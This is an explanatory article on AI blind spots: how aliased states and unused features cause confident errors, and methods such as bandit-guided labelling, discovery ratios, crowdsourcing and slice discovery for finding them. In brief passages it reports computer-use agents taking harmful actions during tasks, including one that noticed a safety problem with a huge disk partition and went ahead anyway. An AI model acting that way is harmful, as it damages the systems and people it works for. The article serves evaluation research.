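# Finding, testing and penalising what an AI system cannot perceive

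## What a blind spot is and why more practice does not remove it

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an AI system errs systematically because it cannot perceive, or does not use, a feature that matters. The system's behaviour often shows no sign of the error, so people who deploy AI systems have to look for blind spots, work out what causes them, and decide what to do about harm that the system could not have foreseen.

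*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving agent that learns in a simulator by reinforcement, which means trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The simulator covers turning, stopping and ordinary traffic, but it has no ambulances or fire engines. When the agent comes near an ambulance on a real road, it confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over, because a road with an ambulance looks the same to it as a road without one. Nothing in the simulator can teach it the difference, so the researchers argue that it cannot learn to act optimally however much simulated experience it gets.

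### Situations that look the same

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. Every system chooses its output from a representation, which is its internal description of its input, rather than from the state itself. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) treats a representation as an estimate of the parts of the state that matter for the task, and assumes that the robot and the human each observe the world only through their own sensors.

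States are aliased when they differ but look identical to the system. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent going from an office to a printer. It may reach either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. If it treats them as one place, it "cannot possibly behave optimally".

Finding the error requires an oracle, which is a person, sensor or other system that can tell the aliased states apart when the tested system cannot, and that supplies labels or corrections. An oracle need not be smarter than the system. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers three-dimensional shape but not colour, while a camera does the reverse. Each could serve as the other's oracle.

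These terms are enough for a formal definition. Let φ(s) be what the agent observes when the real state is s, and let π(o) be the action it chooses on observing o. Let A(s, a) be the oracle's verdict on action a in state s, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. Then the observation o is a blind spot, written B(o) = 1, under this condition:

B(o) = 1 if and only if there is a real state s with φ(s) = o and A(s, π(o)) = 1.

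In words, a state as the agent sees it is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real state that maps to it. (The 2018 paper prints the formula without the condition φ(s) = o and supplies it in the sentence that follows. The condition matters: without it, an action would count as a blind spot for being wrong in some real state that looks nothing like the one at hand.)

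The journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, makes the ambulance case concrete. The agent receives the same observation from an ambulance and a big white car. It drives on either way, which is fine for the car but unacceptable for the ambulance, so the shared observation is a blind spot. One ambulance is enough to reveal this. The agent could pass a thousand white cars correctly without ruling out a blind spot, because the next vehicle with the same appearance may be an ambulance.

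The definition also depends on which actions are valid, because aliased states do no harm as long as one action suits all of them. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a single-author company preprint, gives the exact condition. A policy that always acts validly exists if and only if, for every observation, the states that produce it share at least one valid action. If k states produce the same observation and no action is valid in more than one of them, even a randomised policy can guarantee success with probability no higher than 1/k. The policy receives the same observation in all k states, so it assigns the same probabilities to its actions in each. Since each action is valid in at most one state, the k probabilities of success add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/k or less.

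Whether the driving agent can learn an acceptable action depends on how strict the oracle is. If the oracle accepts only the best action, the agent must drive on when the road is clear and pull over for an ambulance, so no single action is acceptable in both states. If the oracle also accepts slowing down whenever a big white vehicle is near, the two states share an acceptable action, and an agent could in principle learn it, though it would then slow down needlessly for every white van. The claim that practice is useless therefore needs qualifying. Practice cannot teach the agent to tell the two states apart, but with the right feedback it may teach one cautious habit that covers both.

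Practice on real roads would not necessarily produce that habit either. Suppose that one in a thousand of these white vehicles is an ambulance and that all mistakes count equally. An agent that always drives on is right 99.9 percent of the time, and more experience with the same inputs can only reinforce that behaviour.

Modern systems can also reason longer or consult copies of themselves when making a decision. Heng tested whether this helps by giving the language model gpt-6-sol 40 tasks. In each, the model read a log of 60 events in which three teams changed one shared setting, and had to identify the current version. With the last event visible, it answered all 40 correctly. With that event hidden, three histories fitted the log equally well, and the model scored 12, 17 and 14 out of 40 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Adding a second model role as a verifier gave 13, and a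 majority vote over five samples gave 13 of 39. None of these scores was significantly above the one in three expected from guessing. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40. Heng designed the tasks so that the log could not distinguish the three histories when the last event was hidden, so the results show what happens when information is missing, but not how often it is missing.

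A new observation that distinguishes the look-alike states does help. It can come from another sensor, an answer from the oracle, or the agent's own past. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes two early approaches. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) had the agent detect aliased states and avoid them, while Chrisman (1992) gave it a short-term memory so that it could work out which hall it was in from the route it had taken.

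### Known and unknown unknowns

In Heng's experiment, the model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the deciding event was hidden. Its answers were mostly wrong, but the lower confidence was a warning that they might be. The driving agent gives no such warning, so its errors are much harder to catch.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) adopts two terms from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015). An input that a model gets wrong is a known unknown if the model has low confidence in its answer, and an unknown unknown if it has high confidence. The paper's example is an image classifier trained on pictures in which every dog is black and every cat is white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn only colour. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

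The usual way to improve a classifier with few labels is active learning, in which people label the inputs the model is least sure about. Active learning would never pick out the white dog, because the model's confidence score comes from the same representation as its answer. If the representation omits the deciding feature, the score cannot reflect the omission. The 2020 paper makes this objection to robots that slow down when their own uncertainty rises, because their uncertainty estimate is also misleading when the representation is incomplete.

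An unknown unknown is a single input, while a blind spot is a kind of situation. To connect the two, Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that confident errors caused by biased training data cluster in particular regions rather than occurring at random. A model that confidently mislabels one white dog, for example, would mislabel other white dogs too. Without this clustering, finding one confident error would not help find others.

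A system that lacks a feature may also behave as though the feature had some fixed value. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) simulated an agent that could not distinguish red from green and showed that an observer could infer from its movements which colour it was assuming. A companion study found something similar when it gave 80 new tasks of Heng's type to Claude Haiku 5.5. In 76 of them, the model named the version that was current before the hidden event, as if the event had changed nothing. It got between 0 and 6 right, depending on the set-up, while guessing would have got about 27 right.

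Language models complicate the distinction because the confidence of their wording can differ from any internal confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and most evaluations reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If so, a model can present a known unknown as fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-examined 14 recent methods for detecting false answers and found that they flag answers expressing uncertainty more often than confident wrong answers, which are more dangerous.

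A model's confidence does not show what it knows, either. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 9 to 43 percent of cases, models gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though they could produce the right one when the prompt was worded differently. The study tested small models from 2024, so the range may not hold for current systems. The finding still raises the question of why a system would answer wrongly when it has what it needs to answer correctly.

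### Four causes

The ambulance and the white dog are both confident errors, but they have different causes. In the driving example, nothing in the agent's input distinguishes an ambulance from a car. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their method on two computer games, where the missing features were the type of a falling fruit and the material of a pipe. Training on the same inputs cannot supply these features. Sometimes, though, an input is missing only because the system did not fetch it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and in some runs placed the fact that made an action harmful in an email that the task did not lead the agent to open. A DeepSeek model opened that email in 48 percent of runs. It took the harmful action in 14 percent of the runs in which it opened the email and 88 percent of those in which it did not. The model may also have been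 more careful in other ways when it opened the email, but the gap is wide.

A network can also receive a feature in its input and then discard it from its internal representation. Practice itself may cause this. *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019) hypothesised that a network trained by reward alone tends to merge states that share the same best action, because the reward provides little signal for separating them. The network then cannot use the difference if it matters later. For example, a network might learn to merge white vans and white cars in a simulator where both always require the same manoeuvre. More of the same practice would entrench this, and only examples in which the difference changes the right answer would counteract it.

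The white dog is a different kind of fault. The classifier's input included nose shape and whiskers, which would have identified the dog, but the classifier relied on colour. Researchers look for such unused features in larger models with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) applied probes to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in cases where the picture conflicted with what language alone would suggest. The probes could read "blue" from the activations equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". More training may well help with this kind of fault, provided that the training data include examples such as white dogs.

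How often each of these causes occurs seems to depend on the system and the task. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that failure to use encoded evidence accounts for 84.4 percent of errors in the vision-language model LLaVA and 70.0 percent in Qwen, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. Those estimates would be a poor guide to the audio model tested in *AuDiR* (2026). Of 201 audio reasoning items, the model solved 59 unaided, another 20 when given the relevant rule, and the remaining 122 only when also given a written description of the sound. These categories are rough, because the model failed 16 of the items it had solved unaided when it was given the rule, and a written description is not the same as better hearing.

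The remaining cause is that the system perceives an effect but does not recognise it as harmful. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They separate observing such an effect from identifying it as undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without recognising that people object to the scratch. Their self-driving car that speeds through puddles does well by its own measure, travel time, and its model contains nothing about pedestrians getting wet. Such a system can practise indefinitely without improving, because it lacks the judgement that the effect is undesirable. A person can supply that judgement without adding a sensor.

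One failure can have several of these causes. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested whether voice models adapt to cues such as a child's voice or a speaker's emotion. The best model recognised emotion only 64.3 percent of the time when asked about it directly, and some models did not know the appropriate response even when the cue was written out. The paper therefore attributes the low scores on emotion to both poor perception and poor knowledge.

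The term "blind spot" does not cover cases where a system perceives a problem and acts anyway. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that acknowledged the safety problem in creating a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, then went ahead because the user had asked for it. A better view of the situation would not have changed the outcome, because the agent had already recognised the danger.

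### Three parties whose sight matters

The evaluator, who judges how the system behaves, can also be blind. So can whoever assigns the penalty, which is a negative score for an outcome in training or in an evaluation. The same person or program may fill both roles, or different ones may.

If only the system is blind, the evaluation detects the harm and training penalises it, but the system cannot connect the penalty to its cause. At most, it can become more cautious about everything that looks the same to it. If only the evaluator is blind, the system can perceive the harm and training can penalise it, but the test result is the same whether or not the system has learned to avoid the harm. If only the party that assigns the penalty is blind, the evaluation records the harm but training does not penalise it, so a system that could have avoided the harm has no incentive to.

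Evaluators with blind spots are easy to find. In τ²-bench Telecom, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a phone company, Heng altered a figure after the agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. With ordinary policy checks in place, the agent acted on the outdated figure in all 10 episodes and received full marks each time. The agent missed the change, and so did the benchmark's grader, which does not penalise acting on outdated figures. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) gradually blurred the images in twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of the answers stayed the same at every level of blur and still earned credit, so a good score did not prove that the model had used the visual detail in question.

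People who evaluate or guide an AI agent can have blind spots too. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) studies how to hand control to the human or the agent, whichever is better placed. This approach depends on the human and the agent failing in different situations, but two AI models may fail in the same ones. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at visual puzzles by cause. On tasks that five or more models failed, a median of 80 percent of the failing models did so for the same reason. If a developer has one such model grade another, the grader may miss the same cue.

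## Searching a dataset for confident errors that form a pattern

A developer looking for a model's confident errors usually has many inputs but few correct labels, because each label must come from an oracle and takes time or money to get. Checking inputs at random wastes most of the budget when errors are rare, and checking those the model is least sure about directs the search away from unknown unknowns. The developer therefore needs another way to choose which inputs to check.

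### Spending a labelling budget

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method treats the model as a black box. It uses the model's answer and confidence score for each input, and needs no access to the training data or the model's internals. The developer picks a critical class, which is an answer that is harmful when wrong, and a confidence threshold, which the researchers set at 0.65. The search covers every input that the model placed in the critical class with confidence above the threshold. In the cat-and-dog example, the critical class is "cat", so the method looks for dogs among the pictures that the model confidently labelled as cats.

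The method first divides this space into groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence scores, because a model has probably handled such inputs by similar logic. If one is an error, its neighbours are worth checking. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of one word and the absence of another. A standard algorithm proposes many candidate descriptions, and the method gives each a penalty, which is lower when the group's members are alike, when they differ from other groups, and when the description is short. Finding the set of groups that covers every input with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard, meaning that no fast exact method is known. The method therefore builds the set greedily, repeatedly adding the group that covers the most remaining inputs relative to its penalty. The resulting total is guaranteed to be at most about ln N times the lowest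 possible, where N is the number of inputs.

The method then has to decide which group to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Each group is a machine, and each request for a label is a pull. The payoff for checking input x is

u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x),

where o(x) is the oracle's label, c is the critical class, and the bracket equals 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. The researchers set γ to 0.2. With a labelling cost of 1 per image, finding an error pays 0.8 and checking a correct answer loses 0.2.

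After drawing once from each group, the algorithm always samples the group with the highest sum of its average payoff so far and an uncertainty bonus, which is large when the group has had few draws. It therefore tends to keep sampling groups that produce errors, but will still return to a group that produced none on its only draw.

Ordinary bandit algorithms assume that a machine's payout stays the same. Here the payout changes, because each labelled input leaves its group and a productive group eventually runs out of errors. The algorithm discounts old results according to how much the group has shrunk. If a group had 100 unchecked inputs when a result came in and has 50 now, that result gets half the weight.

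Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, with a budget that covered 20 percent of the search space. For three, they removed particular kinds of example from the training data. For the fourth, they trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books. The entropy of the errors across groups, which falls as errors concentrate in fewer groups, was 32 to 37 percent lower than when they shuffled the inputs among groups of the same sizes. On the cat-and-dog images, the whole method lost less payoff, relative to an ideal search, than random checking or checking the least confident answers. It also beat two methods that looked for images unlike the training data, even though only those two had access to that data.

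The search moved between three groups of images. It often sampled a small group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and it kept returning to a group of brown dogs. It sampled less from a group of white cats, which resembled the training data and contained few errors.

The method assumes that errors cluster, as the previous section explained, and that the features available to the search can describe the clusters. The white dog example meets the second assumption because the data describe more than the dog's colour. The ambulance example does not meet it if the driving log contains only what the agent observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that without distinguishing features, no algorithm would do better than blind search. But the features need not be the model's own. A developer who adds readings from another sensor to the log may be able to search for errors that the agent's observations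 could never reveal.

### Errors that the confidence score already predicts

A model that reports 65 percent confidence should be wrong about 35 times in 100. If a search labels 100 such answers and finds 35 errors, it has confirmed that the score was accurate and has found nothing the developer could not have expected. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, raise this objection to searches that count every error above a fixed threshold as a discovery. They propose to judge a search by its standardized discovery ratio:

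SDR = (number of errors found) ÷ (sum of 1 − confidence over all labelled inputs).

The denominator is the number of errors expected from the model's confidence. Suppose a search labels 100 items, each with a confidence of 90 percent. The expected number of errors is 10, so finding 25 gives a ratio of 2.5. If half of the items had a confidence of 90 percent and half 70 percent, the expected number would be 5 + 15 = 20, and the same 25 errors would give a ratio of 1.25. Maurer and Bennette adapted the measure from medical statistics, where hospitals compare patient deaths with the number expected from the patients' initial risk.

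Earlier searches look much weaker by this measure. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) first adjusted the confidence scores of three image classifiers on validation data, so that the remaining errors would be less likely to come from badly scaled scores. They then ran each search 1,000 times with a budget of 50 labels. On pictures of cats and dogs and of footwear, the search by Lakkaraju and colleagues had an average ratio near 1, and so did random sampling. Both reached almost 2 on a dataset of faces, but that classifier had been trained on colour pictures and tested on grey ones. This made it generally overconfident, so even random sampling could find more errors than expected.

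Ranking the searches by the number of errors they found would have given a different order. A search that took the least confident answers above the threshold found more errors than most of the others, because those answers were the most likely to be wrong.

For each image, the search that Bennette and colleagues propose measures how much the pixels must change before the model changes its answer, then compares this with the usual amount for answers of the same confidence. Images that need unusually little change go to the oracle first. On the cat-and-dog images, the search found about four times the expected number of errors after 20 labels, and more than twice the expected number after 50. The first errors were mostly dogs with light fur or against a light background, which fits the training data, where all the cats were light. The falling ratio suggests that the method is best for finding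 the first few errors, which another search could then use as starting points.

*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to text and numerical data. For a sentence classifier that was barely overconfident on the class in question, the new search had a ratio close to 1 and all the others fell below 1. On a dataset of speech sounds, where the classifier was more overconfident, the new search settled near 2. A search with a ratio below 1 can still return genuine errors, but it finds fewer than the confidence scores alone would predict.

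A high ratio from a guided search suggests that the model is overconfident but does not prove it. The 2020 paper proves that if a large random sample has an expected ratio above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence, but a guided search does not sample at random. A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be too high for one group of inputs. For example, a model may be right on 90 percent of all the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, yet wrong on a quarter of those that involve white dogs. Such a group is still worth finding for someone looking for blind spots.

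The ratio is unstable at very high confidence. Ten answers at 99 percent confidence should contain 0.1 errors on average, so a single error produces a ratio of 10. Relying on the ratio also means assuming that whoever uses the model takes its confidence into account. If a system acts the same way at 70 percent as at 99 percent, the errors expected from the confidence score will do harm too, and a developer has reason to look for them.

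### Paying people to find failures

All of these searches are limited to data that someone has already collected, so they cannot find a white dog if the collection contains none. To find missing cases, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to look for web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Advertisers use such classifiers to keep their adverts away from objectionable pages.

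Random checks are a poor way to find these failures. Less than 0.1 percent of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer has to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed. About 1,000 of those pages will be harmless ones that it wrongly flagged.

The researchers recruited the workers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them a token amount for submitting pages, plus up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the classifier. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence, which directed the workers' effort towards unknown unknowns. The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited up to several hours for reviewers to judge their pages, so they could not tell what was working. When workers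 could see the classifier's answer immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hateful, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and always claimed that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the task by type of error, so that a worker looking for missed hate speech earned nothing from falsely flagged pages.

In the final version, 27 percent of the pages submitted for the hate-speech task exposed an error, compared with 9 percent of pages in the firm's usual check, a random sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. The classifier was fully confident in a quarter of the errors the workers found. These results show that people can find confident errors that the usual check tends to miss, but they do not estimate how often the classifiers fail in use, because the workers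 chose pages to defeat them. Attenberg and colleagues report that the errors formed coherent areas rather than isolated cases.

People can also look for a model's errors using what an algorithm has learned about the model. Vandenhof and Law, in *Contradict the Machine*, approximate a model's confident predictions with decision rules, then ask workers to invent examples that contradict them. Given the rule that light-coloured animals are cats, a worker might suggest a white dog without having seen the model fail on one.

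### Grouping errors into slices

A developer who sees a model label one white dog "cat" cannot tell from that error alone what to fix. The cause might be the colour of the fur, the snow behind the dog or the angle of its head. Slice discovery tries to find the cause by automatically grouping the model's errors on data that already have correct labels. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs of zebras with people, and the aim is to find slices on which the model does worse than average.

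*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of examples on which the model's average loss exceeds its average loss on all data by more than a chosen margin ε. The group should also be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it. Developers search data that the model has not trained on, because a large network often fits its training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to group.

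Two methods illustrate the procedure. One is Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022. The other is PlaneSpot, which Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Both go through the following steps:

1. Embed the images. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar images have similar numbers. PlaneSpot takes this list from the tested model itself and compresses it to two numbers. Domino uses CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, and keeps 128 numbers.
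2. Cluster the images with the errors in view. PlaneSpot adds the tested model's confidence in the correct answer as a third number, so that images end up together if they look alike to the model and it does badly on them. It then fits a set of bell-shaped clusters and uses a statistical criterion to choose how many there should be.
3. Rank the clusters. PlaneSpot multiplies each cluster's error rate by its number of errors. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, which puts it ahead of a cluster of 5 images with 4 errors, at 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.
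4. Describe each cluster in words. A person can look at its images and say what they have in common. Domino can also do this automatically by comparing the cluster with a large collection of phrases in CLIP's embedding and retrieving the closest.

The method's preference for errors can make the last step misleading. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90 percent of photographs of zebras with people. A slice discovery method might return only the 10 percent it got wrong. Someone who inspected that cluster would see that every picture showed zebras with people and that the model got every one wrong, and could easily conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

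### How many planted blind spots the methods find

Measuring how well slice discovery works requires knowing a model's true blind spots, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains models to have chosen blind spots. Each model learns to report whether a picture contains a square. The researchers plant a blind spot by mislabelling every training picture of a particular kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models were about 99 percent accurate outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

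The scores rest on two definitions. A group that the method returns belongs to a true blind spot if at least a proportion λp of its images come from that blind spot. The method covers a true blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contain at least a proportion λr of its images. This allows "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" to count jointly as finding "zebras", since a user could put the two together. Then:

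- The discovery rate is the share of true blind spots that the method covers.
- The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no true blind spot.

If a model has three blind spots and a method returns ten groups that cover two of them, the discovery rate is two thirds. If one of the ten groups belongs to none of the three blind spots, the false discovery rate is 10 percent.

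Plumb and colleagues tested four methods on 100 synthetic set-ups, each with one to three planted blind spots, and set both thresholds at 0.8. They repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. The model had to detect whether a picture contained an animal, and the planted blind spots were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". Because real photographs are harder, they lowered both thresholds to 0.5.

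| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

So even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots in photographs, under a more lenient test than the one it had passed on synthetic images. Plumb and colleagues give no false discovery rate for the photographs, because a model that learns from real pictures also develops blind spots that nobody planted, so a group that matches none of the planted ones may still be a real failure. The low false discovery rates on synthetic images somewhat understate how often the methods were wrong, because the calculation counted only as many top-ranked groups as the discovery rate required and left out set-ups in which a method found nothing.

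All four methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, and most did worse when the blind spots were narrower and therefore rarer. Both trends held for photographs. Much of the trouble came from methods merging two true blind spots into one group. Earlier evaluations had mostly used models with a single blind spot, so they probably overstated how well the methods would work on an ordinary model. Plumb and colleagues also cite work showing that repairing one blind spot often makes a model worse on others, and a developer will not notice the decline if the search missed those other blind spots.

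It is uncertain how far these figures apply to blind spots that arise naturally. A model trained on wrong labels for every zebra learns a consistent error, whereas a natural weakness may be partial and have several causes. The methods' results also depend strongly on their settings. The researchers could tune those settings on synthetic data, where they knew the blind spots, but a developer with a real model has no list of known blind spots to tune against.

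### Whether people describe the slices correctly

Finding the right images is useful only if someone can say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They used an image model's natural errors rather than planting any. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each looked at 12 groups of up to 20 photographs. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors, and the students did not know which. For each group, the students described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on.

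This produced 180 hypotheses. To check one, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that fitted the description, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of the same kind of object. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

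Of these 136 hypotheses, 70 (51 percent) were correct. The share correct was 35 percent for random errors, 49 percent for PlaneSpot and 73 percent for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Slice discovery can therefore help, but people still drew many wrong conclusions from the groups that PlaneSpot and Domino found.

Domino performed best here, while PlaneSpot had the higher discovery rate for planted blind spots in photographs. The two studies measured different things, and a method can isolate the right images without making their common property obvious to a person. Domino may also have benefited because the researchers checked the hypotheses on matching photographs they found with CLIP, the same model Domino uses to group images.

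The students could not tell from a slice's appearance whether their hypothesis was correct. They rated groups from both algorithms as easier to describe than random errors, and found that on average about 13 of the 20 photographs fitted their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of fitting photographs had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60 percent of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms.

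Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' design causes this. The algorithms select for errors, so they can return a coherent set of failures from a group that the model generally handles well, as in the example of zebras with people. The students also disagreed. Three of them saw each slice, and they all gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms and three different descriptions for 30 percent. All three described one slice as "broccoli on pizza", but a developer who asks only one colleague to interpret a slice can't tell whether others would describe it the same way.

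### Testing each description on fresh data

A description of a slice is a hypothesis that has to be tested on new data before anyone acts on it. The images it was based on cannot confirm it, since they were selected partly because the model failed on them, and a high error rate among them is therefore guaranteed.

To run the test, a developer fixes the wording of the description and decides how large an accuracy gap would matter, then collects new inputs that fit the description, without looking at the model's answers. The sample must include the inputs that the model gets right. If the description is "zebras with people", the developer compares the model's accuracy on new photographs of zebras with people and of zebras in general. It also helps to change one part of the description at a time. If the model does just as badly on zebras without people, the people were irrelevant and the blind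 spot is wider than the description.

The sample must be large enough to show the gap. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 50 percent, chance alone can move the accuracy measured on 15 photographs by about 25 percentage points in either direction (a 95 percent range). With 40 photographs the range is about 15 points in either direction, and with 100 it is about 10. The study by Johnson and colleagues used samples of 15 to 40, so some of its verdicts must also be wrong. When a developer tests many descriptions, on average one in 20 false ones will pass at the usual 5 percent significance level, so a description that passes narrowly is worth testing on a second sample.

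Rare groups are the hardest to test. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 hypotheses because too few photographs matched them, and slice discovery is also weakest on rare blind spots. A developer may have to photograph or construct such cases.

### Language models that propose and test descriptions

Until recently, slice discovery mostly grouped the errors first and described the groups afterwards. *HiBug2* (2025) starts with the descriptions. A model that handles both images and text generates attributes relevant to the task, such as the background or the colour of an object, and labels the images with them. The method then searches for combinations of attributes with high error rates, so each slice comes with a description of what its images have in common. However, the number of combinations grows very quickly, so *HiBug2* needs a special algorithm to search them. It also cannot find a group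 that no attribute describes, so it still relies on a version of the second assumption of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

Other methods use language to find the cause of an error. One of them, LADDER, retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind a model's mistakes, then treats the images that lack those attributes as a candidate slice. This description comes from *CASPER* (2026), a paper about choosing which tests to repeat after a change to a system built on a language model.

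A fluent description may still have little to do with how the tested model works. *CB-SLICE* (2026) makes this objection to Domino and similar methods, which get their explanations from a separate model with its own errors and biases. The separate model might describe a slice as "dogs in snow" because snow is prominent in its embedding, while the tested model was reacting to the colour of the fur. *CB-SLICE* avoids this by looking for slices among the concepts that the tested model uses. That requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can name and then bases its answer on them, and most deployed models are not built this way.

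For language models there is usually no fixed dataset that covers everything people might ask. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use one language model to write new questions for another. The search starts from questions in an existing benchmark and grows a tree, in which each new question is a variation on an earlier one. One branch of the search looks for topics it has not yet covered. The other makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name, to see whether a failure recurs. To choose which question to expand, the method gives each candidate v, reached from question u, the score

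p(v) + β · √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where p(v) is the share of variations on v that the tested model has failed, N counts how often the search has expanded a question, and β sets the weight of exploration. This is the same balance that Lakkaraju and colleagues used for their groups: go back to what has produced errors, but give neglected places a chance.

The method uses only questions with verifiable answers, and the model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to check the answers. Without these checks, an error in the answer key would look like a failure of the tested model.

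To turn failures into descriptions, the method has GPT-5.2 write a short account of what went wrong on each question, then embeds the question and the account together. Without the account, the clusters would mostly reflect topics, so an arithmetic slip and a misread question would land in the same cluster if both were about trains. A language model then describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some at its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs help to show the limits of the problem, which the cluster of misclassified zebras did not.

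Huang and colleagues ran the search on 12 language models, starting from five benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, Grok-4.1-fast got 35 to 47 percent of the questions wrong, and the older GPT-4o-mini got 56 to 76 percent wrong. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the search deliberately stays close to earlier failures. They also include errors made at every level of confidence, because the method records only whether an answer was wrong. Without confidence scores, it cannot separate unknown unknowns from known unknowns or be used to calculate a standardized discovery ratio.

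People can also check the groups while they form. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might consist of comments about one demographic group. An annotator judges whether selected errors share the same pattern, and the method selects the errors whose grouping is least certain. On several slices, it assigned errors with competitive accuracy using only 2 to 10 percent of the available labels. Uncertainty is a useful guide here because the annotator already knows that the model was wrong, and only the error's group is in doubt. Because people had defined the slices beforehand, the result is stronger evidence that the method saves labelling effort than that it finds unsuspected failures.

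These figures are not comparable to the 73 percent that Johnson and colleagues measured for Domino. A failure rate on generated questions measures how productive a search was, and accuracy in assigning errors to known slices measures how much labelling it saved. Since neither measures the share of descriptions that hold up on new cases, they are not evidence that language models have made the descriptions more reliable.

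A developer can measure that share directly. Someone who has seen only the description writes new questions that fit it, and others on the same topics and of similar difficulty that do not. If the tested model fails 40 percent of the first set and 38 percent of the second, the description barely helps predict failure, however well it fitted the original failures. A language model can write these questions cheaply, but it may have the same gap as the model under test and never produce the questions that would expose it. Web search and code can correct its answers but do not supply the missing questions. To get those, the developer still needs people who are rewarded for finding failures, or a question writer known to fail in different places.

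## Mapping the situations an acting agent cannot tell apart

The searches described so far start from an existing collection of inputs. An acting agent produces its own inputs, because each action affects what it meets next. The situations available for checking therefore depend on who is in control. For example, a recording of an expert driver may never include the situations the agent gets itself into.

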